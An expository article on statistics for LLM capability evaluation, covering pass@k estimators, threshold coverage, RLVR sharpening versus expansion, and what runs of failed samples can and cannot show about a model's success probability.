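# Can finite sampling show that a model has crossed its capability boundary?

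## What a capability boundary is and how sampling looks for it

A language model's capability boundary is the edge of the set of problems it can solve. Researchers mostly look for it by repeated sampling. They give the model one problem many times, check every answer, and count the problem as solved if any answer is correct. Repetition matters because the model's answers can vary. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the software that runs it picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the model can fail a problem nine times and solve it on the tenth.

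One correct answer shows that a model can produce a correct answer, but even a long run of wrong answers doesn't show that it can't, because the next sample might be correct. The number of problems solved in a sampling experiment is therefore a lower bound on the number the model can solve. This makes it hard to show that a model has crossed its boundary, which requires knowing where the boundary was. Researchers must also define "can solve" before statistics can help, and they use at least three definitions. The same training run can look like a new ability under one definition and a gain in reliability under another.

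### One problem, many answers

A verifier is the program or judge that marks an answer to a problem correct or incorrect. For programming problems, it usually runs the submitted code against a set of tests. For mathematics, it usually compares the final answer with the known one. The success probability p is the chance that one sampled answer from a given model to a single problem passes the verifier, under fixed sampling conditions. An evaluator can't observe p directly, but can estimate it as c/n, where n is the number of answers sampled and c is the number that were correct.

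A model's probability of success can vary widely between problems in the same benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 hand-written programming exercises with an average of 7.7 tests each. On three exercises that the paper gives as examples, the probability that a single answer from Codex passes is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex solved 28.8% of the full set with one answer per exercise and 70.2% with 100 answers per exercise.

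The usual measure for this kind of result is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems. For a single problem with a known success probability p per attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The Codex exercise with p = 0.005 has a pass@1 of 0.5% and a pass@100 of about 39%.

Since p is unknown, evaluators have to estimate pass@k. Drawing exactly k answers and noting whether any passed gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 answers per problem and, for values of k up to 100, computed

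1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer selections that contain no correct answer, and subtracting it from one leaves the share that contain at least one. Suppose n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3. There are 120 ways to pick three answers out of ten, and 56 ways to pick three out of the eight wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. A tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 0.2 into the formula for known p, which gives 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, and an overshoot in c/n adds less than an equal undershoot takes away.

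The better estimator is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but on a single problem with c = 0 it equals zero for every k, whatever the value of p.

p depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. One of these settings is temperature, which evens out the odds between tokens when it is high and favours the most likely tokens when it is low. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, where the answers vary more. The boundary measured at one temperature may therefore differ from the boundary at another.

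### Base models and RLVR

The question of whether a model has crossed its capability boundary became pressing with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on answers that a verifier can grade. The base model is the model before the training being studied. Often it has only been pretrained on a large body of text, though coding experiments commonly start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions.

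Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models this way with several algorithms. The model generates several answers to each training problem (eight in their main runs), the verifier scores each answer 1 or 0, and the update makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If all eight answers fail, every score equals the average, so the correctness reward contributes nothing to the update on that problem.

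RLVR learns from correct answers that the model already produces occasionally, so it may only make those answers more frequent. This effect is called sharpening, where training raises p on problems already in the solvable set. Expansion means that training adds new problems to the set. People had reasons to hope for expansion, since reinforcement learning has let programs discover their own strategies in Go and Atari games. Yue and colleagues concluded from their sampling experiments that current RLVR sharpens, but other researchers have contested this. Classifying a result as sharpening or expansion requires a solvable set with a definite boundary.

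### Any chance above zero

The broadest definition counts a problem as solvable if p is above zero. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for models that can run searches before they answer. The boundary then includes every problem that a model would solve at least once under unlimited resampling.

The definition is far too broad. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) points out that 1 − (1 − p)^k approaches 1 as k grows, for any p above zero. The definition therefore excludes only problems where p is exactly zero, which is almost never the case for an ordinary language model.

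A model gives every possible answer some probability because it uses softmax to turn its raw token scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token in the vocabulary gets some probability at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it is also positive. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives the same result by treating softmax as the solution to an optimisation problem whose entropy term keeps every probability above zero. Even strings that look like mistakes get some probability. For example, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) examines how a model assigns probability to familiar text split into tokens in ways that its own tokenizer never would.

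If a problem counts as solvable whenever a model has a nonzero chance of writing a correct answer, then nearly every problem worth posing is solvable, even for a network with random weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, choosing tokens uniformly at random produces a given 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts, which is still a nonzero chance.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even uniform sampling over the vocabulary would produce the correct reasoning by chance. They reply that the base models in their experiments succeed at a k of 128 or 1,024, which is practical to run. The reply is sensible, but it changes the definition of the boundary by limiting the number of samples. Zhai and colleagues make the same change when they define their boundary by unlimited resampling but measure it with 64 attempts per problem. If the software doesn't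 block unlikely tokens, the unlimited definition, taken literally, would put practically every test question inside the base model's boundary and leave training nothing to add.

Some tokens do have a probability of exactly zero, because the sampling software excludes them. Many evaluators use top-p, or nucleus, sampling. At each step, the software keeps the smallest group of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.95. It drops all other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. (The p in "top-p" refers to this share, not to success probability.) *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the dropped tokens unreachable under that setting, and they can be ordinary words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a probability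 of 0.96 to "is". A top-p setting of 0.95 then leaves "is" as the only possible continuation, although "was" would also be good English.

If every correct answer to a problem requires a token that truncation drops, the model's success probability p on that problem is exactly zero. It is also zero if the shortest correct answer is longer than the length cap. Chen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues all sampled with top-p at 0.95, and Yue and colleagues also stopped answers at 16,384 tokens, so some of the problems their models missed may have had a p of exactly zero. No run of failures could distinguish such a problem from one with a p of 10^−30. These zeros disappear once the evaluator turns off truncation and lifts the cap, so they are a poor candidate for the limit of what the model can do.

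### A chance above a threshold

The obvious fix is to require more than a tiny probability of success. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems on which p is at least a threshold τ. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise set the boundary at a small positive probability. They distinguish it from what they call empirical support, the set of questions with at least one recorded success.

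Dragoi and colleagues give an example that shows what the threshold adds. Model A has p = 0.5 on every problem in a set. Model B has p = 1 on half of the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but A's pass@10 is 0.999 while B's is still 0.5, and A looks stronger on pass@k at every k above 1. On Cover@τ, which model looks stronger depends on τ. B covers half of the problems at every τ above 0, while A covers all of them up to τ = 0.5 and none beyond that.

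The two measures have an exact relation. For a single problem,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, taken from τ = 0 to τ = p.

Differentiating the left side with respect to p confirms this. Averaging over problems turns the right side into a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at threshold τ. This weighting is the Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 the weight is uniform, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight concentrates near zero, with mean 1/(k + 1). At k = 100, about 99.4% of the weight lies on thresholds below 0.05, and at k = 1,024 the same share lies below 0.005. A pass@1,024 score is therefore almost the same whether a model solves a problem one time in a hundred or every time.

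One can also read the relation as a soft threshold on p. When k is large, a problem with p equal to 1/k contributes about 0.63 to pass@k. Problems with p well above 1/k contribute nearly 1, and those with p well below it contribute nearly 0. Reporting pass@k at a large k therefore implicitly sets τ near 1/k.

The choice of metric and threshold can reverse a ranking. Dragoi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several RLVR algorithms and tested the results on probability questions unlike those in training. At large k, the starting model clearly outperformed the trained ones. It also did well on Cover@τ for τ below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. The ranking of trained models can also change with τ. On a set of integration problems, the model trained with GRPO covered 66% of problems at τ = 0.2, against 62% for a model trained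 with KL-Cov, a variant meant to preserve variety in the answers. At τ = 0.8, the KL-Cov model covered 56% and the GRPO model 49%.

Dragoi and colleagues want τ to be high enough to screen out guessing. The test set for the probability questions in their paper has only 30 possible answers, so someone who picks among them at random has a pass@100 of about 97%. A threshold of 0.05 would exclude that guesser. This is a good argument for some minimum, but it doesn't establish one value for all uses. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so τ limits how many attempts a success can take on average. A programmer with a reliable test suite may be content with one working program in a thousand tries, because the tests will find it, but someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs a p close to 1. Two people with different uses can therefore disagree about the boundary without either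 being mistaken about the model.

### At least one success within a budget

Most experiments count a problem as inside the boundary if at least one of a stated number of answers passes, which an evaluator can check without knowing p. Yue and colleagues, for example, treat a problem as within the model's potential scope if any of the k samples is correct. They chose pass@k over the usual average score because an average over few attempts can hide problems that the model would solve with more.

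The boundary depends on the sampling budget even when the model stays the same, and budgets vary widely. Yue and colleagues used 128 answers per problem on some mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on harder ones, while Wu and colleagues used up to 16,384 on some puzzle tasks. If each answer has a probability p = 0.002 of being correct, a model has about a 12% chance of solving the problem within 64 answers and an 87% chance within 1,024, and it is practically certain to solve it within 16,384.

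This definition also differs from the other two in describing the result of an experiment, namely that at least one of n answers passed. A statement that p is above τ describes the model under given settings. The two are easy to confuse. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) defines pass@k for a problem as 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, which is a property of the model, but then describes it in practice as the fraction of problems solved at least once within k attempts, which is a count from an experiment. For the Codex exercise with p = 0.005 and a budget of 100, the model has a 39% chance of solving the problem at least once, so about six experiments in ten would record it as unsolved. The observed solved set therefore depends partly on luck, especially for problems with p near or below 1/n. Confidence bounds give a fairly simple answer to how small p must be after a given run of failures.

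### A task of twenty steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model does each step correctly half the time, independently of the others, and the verifier accepts only a run with all 20 right. The model's success probability is 0.5 to the power 20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Training then raises it to 0.5, which requires reliability on each step to rise from 50% to about 96.6%. The definitions can disagree about whether this training expanded the model's boundary or sharpened an ability it already had.

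| Definition of "can solve" | Base model, p about one in a million | Trained model, p = 0.5 | Name for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p above zero | inside | inside | sharpening |
| p at least one in ten million | inside | inside | sharpening |
| p at least 0.01 | outside | inside | expansion |
| one success in 1,024 answers | inside in about 1 experiment in 1,000 | inside | expansion, nearly always |
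| one success in 3.1 million answers | inside in about 95 experiments in 100 | inside | sharpening, usually |

The training is the same in every row. Even with 16,384 answers per experiment, the base model would succeed at least once in fewer than 2 experiments out of 100, so a realistic sampling study would almost certainly report this task as newly solved.

The argument for calling the change sharpening is that the base model could already do every step, and training only made it more reliable. The argument for calling it expansion is that before training, a user would have had to generate and check about a million answers for each success, compared with two afterwards, so in practice succeeding that rarely was no different from never succeeding.

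The disagreement is partly about where checking happens. If the user can verify each step before going on to the next, the base model needs about two tries per step, or 40 in all, so it could do the task easily from the start. The one-in-a-million figure applies when the verifier checks only the final answer. Steps in real tasks are rarely independent and rarely come with separate checks, so the calculation doesn't carry over directly. But it does show that a model can have a tiny p even if it has every individual skill the task requires. It also shows that RLVR on this task alone would have very few successes to reinforce, since with eight answers per round, a success would appear in only about one of every 131,000 rounds. Training on shorter or easier problems that share the same steps would be more likely to work.

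Either word can be correct here, depending on how the boundary is defined. "Expansion" is correct if the boundary is set by a threshold of 0.01 or a budget of 1,024 samples, but incorrect if the boundary is any p above zero. Evidence can't settle a claim of expansion until the claim specifies a threshold or a budget.

### What people mean by a crossing

"The model crossed its boundary" can also stand for three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

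A claim of gain is that the trained model solves problems its base model could not. Zhai and colleagues define capability expansion this way, as at least one problem that the trained model can solve and the base model cannot solve at any sampling budget. One verified success shows that the trained model can solve a problem, but recorded failures can never fully establish that the base model cannot. Denying a gain is easier. If the base model has a verified success on every problem that the trained model solved, there was no gain on those problems, whether "solvable" means a success probability above zero or success within the budget that produced those successes.

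Another claim is that the trained model has lost the ability to solve problems its base model could solve. Yue and colleagues report such losses, finding that the boundary often narrows as RLVR training goes on. The base model's successes have been observed, so the claim depends on what the trained model's failures show. If any p above zero counts as being able to solve a problem, softmax rules out losses as well as gains, because it gives every output a nonzero probability. A claim of loss therefore needs a threshold or a budget, as a claim of gain does.

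The last kind uses a written standard instead of a base model. A developer or a government may decide in advance that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can carry out a certain cyberattack or give real help with a weapon, and then test whether a new model has reached that level. One verified success is enough if the standard is that the model can do the task at all, but if the standard requires reliability, the evaluator needs a decent estimate of p. A finding that the model has not reached the level is based on failures, and it is usually what a developer hopes to report before a release.

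## What a run of failures shows

With a sound verifier (one that never passes a wrong answer), a single success proves that p is above zero. A run of failures can't prove that p is zero, but it limits how large p could plausibly be, and that limit falls as the run gets longer.

A single success proves little except that p is positive. At 95% confidence, one success in 64 answers rules out only values of p below about 0.08%. A problem can therefore enter the observed solved set while its p remains almost unknown.

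Standard error bars do not show the uncertainty that remains after a run of failures. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that when a problem has no successes, its estimated pass@k and standard error are both zero. Evaluators usually calculate the error from the observed success rate, and the variance formula gives zero when that rate is zero. A table of results could then show 0 ± 0 for a problem whose true success rate p might be several percent. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks. Neither version succeeded on 35 of them, so the usual formula gives each of those 35 an error of zero.

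### The bound after n failures

The bound starts from the same expression as pass@k, the probability (1 − p)^n that n independent samples all fail. The upper confidence bound is the largest p still compatible with the failures at a stated confidence level. For 95% confidence, set the probability of n failures equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any larger p, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

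Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three and use it for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect. It is slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative.

| Failures in a row (n) | Exact 95% upper bound on p | 3/n | The bound as a success rate |
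|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 1 in 22 |
| 128 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1 in 43 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.29% | 1 in 342 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1 in 3,339 |

The bound is very loose for the small groups of answers that RLVR uses in training. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, gives a bound of 31% for eight failures and 17% for 16. When all eight answers in a GRPO group fail, the model might still solve that problem nearly one time in three.

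The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound below the true p at most 5% of the time, whatever p is. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that p lies below the bound on a particular problem. Calculating that probability would require assumptions about how likely different values of p were before sampling.

An evaluator doesn't have to fix n in advance, because this bound, unlike many confidence bounds, stays valid even if they watch the results and choose when to stop. As the failures accumulate, the bound falls and eventually drops below the true p. The evaluator can be wrong only if the model has failed every time up to that point, which has a probability under 5% no matter how long the sampling continues. *CITE* (2026) uses the same argument to prove a version that covers every possible answer to a prompt at once. After 64 samples, its formula says that each answer that hasn't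 yet appeared has a probability below about 8.2%, with a 5% chance of being wrong about at least one of them.

### Many problems at once

The bounds in the table apply to one problem at a time. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, each with p just above 4.6%. Each has an almost 5% chance of producing 64 failures in a row, so about five of them will, and an evaluator who uses the table will wrongly conclude that p is below 4.6% for those five.

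A statement about all the problems together needs a stricter standard for each one. The chance of at least one mistake is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, even if the problems are similar and the mistakes are related, so the evaluator can divide the 5% by the number of problems. For 100 problems this leaves 0.05% each, and the bound after 64 failures becomes 1 − 0.0005^(1/64), or about 11%. To bring the bound back to 4.6% for all 100 at once, the evaluator would need 163 failures on each.

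The divisor is the number of problems tested, including those the model solved. If the model fails every attempt on 100 of a benchmark's 500 problems, the evaluator still had 500 chances to be misled by an unlucky run, so the bound for each of those 100 is about 13%.

An evaluator who cares only about the average p across many problems can bound it much more tightly. If the evaluator picks 100 problems before sampling and the model fails all 64 attempts on each, those 6,400 failures put the average p below about 0.05% at 95% confidence. But one problem could still have a p of 4.6% if the other 99 have a p of zero.

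*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates an average, the rate at which a fixed number of samples will contain no acceptable answer to a new question. It counts the questions in a calibration set for which this happened, adds one, and divides by the size of the set plus one. Averaged over repeated draws of the calibration set, the result is at least as high as the true failure rate if the new question comes from the same source as the old ones. This is useful for choosing a sampling budget, but as Hu and colleagues say, it doesn't identify which questions will fail.

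### The cost of a strong negative claim

To claim with 95% confidence that a model's success rate p on a problem is below 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000, failures in a row. At 10,000 tokens an answer, the researcher would have to generate about 300 million tokens for that one problem.

Ten thousand tokens per answer is realistic for a model that reasons at length. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of about 10,500 reasoning tokens per answer for a small Qwen model on four mathematics benchmarks. They also found that models use nearly all the tokens they are allowed on problems they never solve, so the average is probably too low for a run of failures. If every failed answer ran to the 16,384-token limit in their experiments, the total would be about 490 million tokens.

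Testing 100 problems takes 30 billion tokens if each bound only has to hold individually. If all 100 bounds must hold at once, each problem needs about 76,000 failures and the total rises to 76 billion tokens. The base model in the twenty-step example has a p of about one in a million, so it would need 3.1 million failures on a single task, or 31 billion tokens, before the bound came down to its true p.

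Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of failures needed by only 2.3, whereas lowering the bound by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten.

Even a large study can fail to rule out a success rate of 1 in 10,000. Wu and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per question from a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 93.3% of the questions at least once. On each of the others, the 8,192 failures put p below about 0.037%, or 1 in 2,700. This is strong evidence that the model would very rarely solve those questions under the same settings. But it could still solve them once in every few thousand attempts, and a training run that generates millions of answers could include such successes.

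### When samples are not independent

All of these figures assume that samples are independent and have the same success probability, p. Milletarì and Kundu state this assumption for a fixed task and a fixed setup of the model, its tools and its environment. Their success probability includes any randomness in the environment, but one attempt must not affect another.

Duplicated answers are the simplest way to get this bound wrong. Some serving software returns a stored answer to a repeated request, and reusing a random seed can also produce duplicates. If 64 recorded answers are 16 different draws that each appear four times, the bound is 17%, not 4.6%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so 64 answers may count as only one draw.

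Shared conditions are harder to notice. A model might solve a problem 20% of the time under half of all reasonable wordings of the prompt and never under the other half. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and draws 64 answers has about a 50% chance of seeing only failures, even though p averages 10% over the wordings. If the evaluator picks a new wording for each answer, the chance of 64 failures drops to about 0.1%. The single-wording experiment gives a correct bound for that wording, but the bound may be badly wrong for the problem across all wordings.

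The same problem can arise when models act through tools. A search service outage can make every attempt in a batch fail, and an attempt that changes a shared database can ruin later ones. If the model sees its earlier attempts and tries to improve on them, p changes from one attempt to the next, so there is no single value for the formula to bound. In most of these cases, failures tend to cluster, so the true bound is looser than the calculated one.

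### How often more samples overturn a zero

Researchers can check whether a problem labeled unsolved stays unsolved by sampling more answers. Zhou and colleagues did this with two models on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. They needed the labels to train a model to give up early on problems it was unlikely to solve. Each larger set of samples contained the smaller one, so a problem could leave the unsolved group but never return.

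Zhou and colleagues found that 19.31% of the problems with no success in eight samples had one by the 16th. The rate fell to 0.43% between 16 and 24 samples, and no problem changed between 24 and 32. They concluded that 16 samples were enough to determine the boundary for their purposes.

For a problem with a fixed p, the chance of a success in the next eight answers is always 1 − (1 − p)^8, however many failures came before. The rate falls across the group because problems with a moderate p are solved early and drop out. The remaining problems have a low p, and we would expect their labels to be stable whether p is zero or merely small, so the falling rate does not show that p is zero.

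Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving each of 200 problems per attempt, and has solved none so far. Eight more answers to each problem would solve about 0.4% of them on average, close to the rate Zhou and colleagues measured between 16 and 24 samples. About 45% of the time, those eight answers would solve none. An evaluator would probably call the "unsolved" labels stable, yet with 1,024 answers per problem, the model would solve about 80 of the 200.

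Zhou and colleagues accept that rare successes can go unobserved, but reply that such problems offer little benefit for the computing they require, so mislabelling them does little harm. This is a good reason to stop at 16 samples when the aim is to save tokens. It doesn't help show that a later success is new, because the problems with a small positive p are the ones that could make sharpening look like expansion.

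Labels don't always settle this quickly, either. Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and accepted an answer if its text was similar enough to the reference. At the strictest setting they report, 13.5% of questions had no acceptable answer after five samples, 10.1% after ten, 8.6% after 15 and 7.6% after 20. With nested samples, about a quarter of the questions with no acceptable answer after five samples had one by ten, as did 15% of the rest by 15 and just over a tenth of those still left by 20. Some of these later successes may be wrong answers that happened to resemble the reference. But the share of questions without an acceptable answer was falling slowly, and nothing in the results suggests that 20 samples were enough to identify every question the model could answer.

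### A "null set" after 128 failures

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a run of failures to define what a model can't do. They trained several models with GRPO on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that chain two to five operations. They explain the gains by multiplying step probabilities, as in the twenty-step example.

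They place a problem in the "null set" if the base model's p is below about 0.023, a threshold they get by applying the rule of three to 128 failures. In the experiments, a problem counts as null if all 128 answers fail. They describe a correct answer to such a problem as "effectively a zero-probability event". After training, 22.6% of the null problems had moved into the "feasible set", where at least 12.5% of answers are correct, and the average success rate on those problems was about 0.60.

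The threshold is statistically sound for one problem, but a p of 0.023 is well above zero. A model with that p succeeds about once in 43 attempts and would almost certainly solve the problem within 1,024 samples. In the paper's own example, a chain of five steps, each with a success probability of 0.3, has a p of 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. Wang and colleagues write that this results in no successes in 128 samples, but the model would get at least one about 27% of the time. With 1,024 samples, it would succeed about 92% of the time. Their theory requires p to be small but positive before training, so "effectively zero" is an odd description of p.

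The test also doesn't quite match the definition. A problem with a p of 0.005 is well inside the null set as defined, but it has about a 47% chance of producing a success in 128 samples, which would exclude it. For a bound that covers all 800 test problems at once for a given base model, 128 failures on a problem only show that its p is below about 7.3%.

A base model with a 12.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 128 times in a row only about four times in 100 million. Assuming independent samples, it is practically certain, even after correcting for 800 problems, that the base models were below 12.5% on every null problem. Wang and colleagues can therefore say that the models went from solving these problems less than one time in eight to solving many of them more often than not. If "can solve" means succeeding at least 12.5% of the time, this is a large expansion.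 But the 128 failures can't show that the solutions were out of the base model's reach.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for p before any sampling, and updates it with the failures. The updated distribution shows how probable different values of p are, which a confidence bound doesn't.

The simplest prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the expected value of p is 1/(n + 2), and p has a 95% probability of being below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). For n = 128, the expected value is 0.77% and the upper limit is 2.3%, nearly identical to the confidence bound. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1. With the same 128 failures, it gives an expected value of 0.39% and an upper limit of about 1.5%.

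Those differences are modest, but both priors assume that p is not exactly zero. Suppose an evaluator instead gives a 50% chance to p being exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values from 0 to 1. After 128 failures, the probability that p is zero rises to 99.2%. That figure depends on the prior, so it does not prove impossibility any more than the confidence bound did. Most of the alternative values of p would very likely have produced a success by then, so the failures nearly ruled them out. If the only alternative to zero had been a p of 1 in 1,000, the same 128 failures would have raised the probability of zero only from 50% to 53%.

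For ordinary sampling from a softmax, there is little reason for the prior to put any weight on p being exactly zero, unless truncation or a length limit blocks every correct answer. It is harder to decide how much weight to put on very small values of p, because a run of practical length gives almost no evidence about them. One reasonable approach is to estimate the prior from the model's success rates on similar problems, which is also how researchers try to forecast what further samples would solve.

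## Estimating what more samples would have solved

An evaluator could try to correct the lower bound by estimating how many more problems the model would have solved with a larger budget. That estimate depends on how p varies across problems, and a few samples per problem give little information about that variation.

If we sample one answer per problem and half of the answers are correct, the result fits both models that earlier illustrated Cover@τ, the one with p = 0.5 on every problem and the one with p = 1 on half of them and p = 0 on the rest. Yet their pass@10 scores are 99.9% and 50%, respectively. A bigger benchmark would not tell them apart, because it would only confirm that the average p is 0.5.

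A second answer to each problem separates the two models, because the first gives one right and one wrong answer on half of the problems and the second never does. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses such disagreements to work out how much a model could gain from majority voting. One answer per problem determines the average of p, and two determine the average of p² as well. Many distributions of p share both averages, so the result is generally a range of possible gains.

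### What n samples per problem can determine

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, extend this kind of argument to pass@k and to any number of samples. An evaluator draws n answers to each problem and tabulates the share of problems with each number of correct answers from 0 to n. A problem with success probability p produces exactly c correct answers with probability C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), which is a polynomial in p of degree n. The table therefore depends on the distribution of p only through its first n moments, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n.

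The failure rate at k attempts, 1 − pass@k, is the expected share of problems that remain unsolved. It equals the average of (1 − p)^k over problems, which depends on the first k moments of p. The table contains all of these moments if k is at most n, but only the first n if k is larger. Testing more problems makes the estimates of those n moments more precise but doesn't provide the higher ones.

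The missing moments can greatly change the estimate. For example, p might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one population of problems, while in another it is about 0.211 for half of the problems and 0.789 for the other half. With three samples per problem, both populations produce the same table, with a quarter of the problems at each count of correct answers from zero to three. After 100 attempts, about 1% of the problems in the first population remain unsolved, compared with about one in 40 billion in the second. Singh and Singh construct a pair like this for n = 64.

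The theorem has exceptions, because some tables fit only one distribution. With two answers per problem, both models in the opening example are exceptions. For example, if the two answers always agree, every p must be 0 or 1, and pass@k follows for every k. (A finite benchmark can show only that they agreed on the problems tested.) In all other cases, Singh and Singh prove that the failure rate beyond n lies in an interval of nonzero width, however many problems the evaluator tests.

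The theorem also applies only to pooled counts, where the evaluator draws problems from a larger population and keeps the table of counts but not the record for each problem. On a fixed benchmark with separate records, the distribution of counts for each problem formally determines its p, but the evaluator still has only n answers to each problem. When all n are wrong, the most the evaluator can report is an upper confidence bound on p.

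Singh and Singh also give a simple interval for the failure rate that needs no assumption about the distribution of p. Let a and b be the ends of a confidence interval for the share of problems with no success in n samples. For any k above n, the failure rate lies between a^(k/n) and b, at the same confidence level. The upper end holds because more attempts can't make a solved problem unsolved. The lower end is the failure rate if every problem had the same p, the case where it falls fastest.

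This interval widens quickly. If exactly 30% of problems are unsolved after n samples, between 9% and 30% will be unsolved after 2n, and between 0.0006% and 30% after 10n. Singh and Singh simulated 20,000 evaluations with 16 samples per problem, based on one model's math results. For k = 1,000, the median 95% interval ran from about 10^−38 to 42%.

### A test with 10,000 samples per problem

For *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers per problem from several openly available models and published which answers were correct. Singh and Singh used these records to see how wide the possible range is in practice. They used the results for two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: MATH, the easier GSM8K, and CodeContests, which contains competitive programming problems.

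They treated each problem's success rate over the 10,000 answers as its true p. They then calculated the table that 16 or 64 samples per problem would produce if there were unlimited problems like these, and found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 that fit the table.

| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000, from the full records | Possible range with n = 16 | Possible range with n = 64 |
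|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 samples per problem, the evaluator could only estimate that the smaller model would fail on between less than 0.1% and about 17% of MATH problems. With 64 samples, the range narrowed to 0.2 percentage points. This looks promising for forecasting, since 64 samples per problem is an ordinary number to draw.

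The narrow ranges assume that the evaluator knows the table exactly, though. At n = 64, Singh and Singh's calculation failed in all four cases with 16 significant digits, failed in two with 50, and worked in all four with 120. On a real benchmark of 128 problems, the share of problems in the largest categories would have a standard error of several percentage points. So the true uncertainty after 64 samples per problem is probably much larger than the last column shows.

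The range also depends on the easy problems, even though the model will solve those anyway. Singh and Singh built sets of 128 problems that shared the same nine hard problems and differed only in the 119 easy ones. With n = 16, the range was about 28 times as wide, relative to its lower end, when the easy problems had p spread between 0.2 and 0.825 as when they all had p between 0.45 and 0.6. One reason is that the model still fails a problem with p = 0.2 on all 16 samples nearly 3% of the time, and the pooled table then mixes that problem with much harder ones.

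On 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, the 70-billion-parameter model gave no correct answer in 10,000 tries. Singh and Singh's 71.3% failure rate treats p as zero on all 87. When they instead estimated p with Jeffreys' prior, which gives every problem a small positive p, the failure rate at k = 1,000 was 67.8%. The difference is modest but grows with larger budgets. If p were one in a million on each of the 87 problems, there would still be about a 42% chance of seeing no correct answer to any of them in 10,000 tries each. A million tries each would then solve about 55 of them, compared with none if p were zero.

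### Extending the curve

To get a single forecast, researchers have to add an assumption about the part of the distribution they can't see. The simplest approach is to fit a curve to the share of problems solved and extend it. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c, which is their name for pass@k, often follows

c ≈ exp(a k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and benchmark. Coverage could rise a long way along such a curve. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The fit wasn't always good, and Brown and colleagues single out Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematical proofs as a case that doesn't follow the curve closely.

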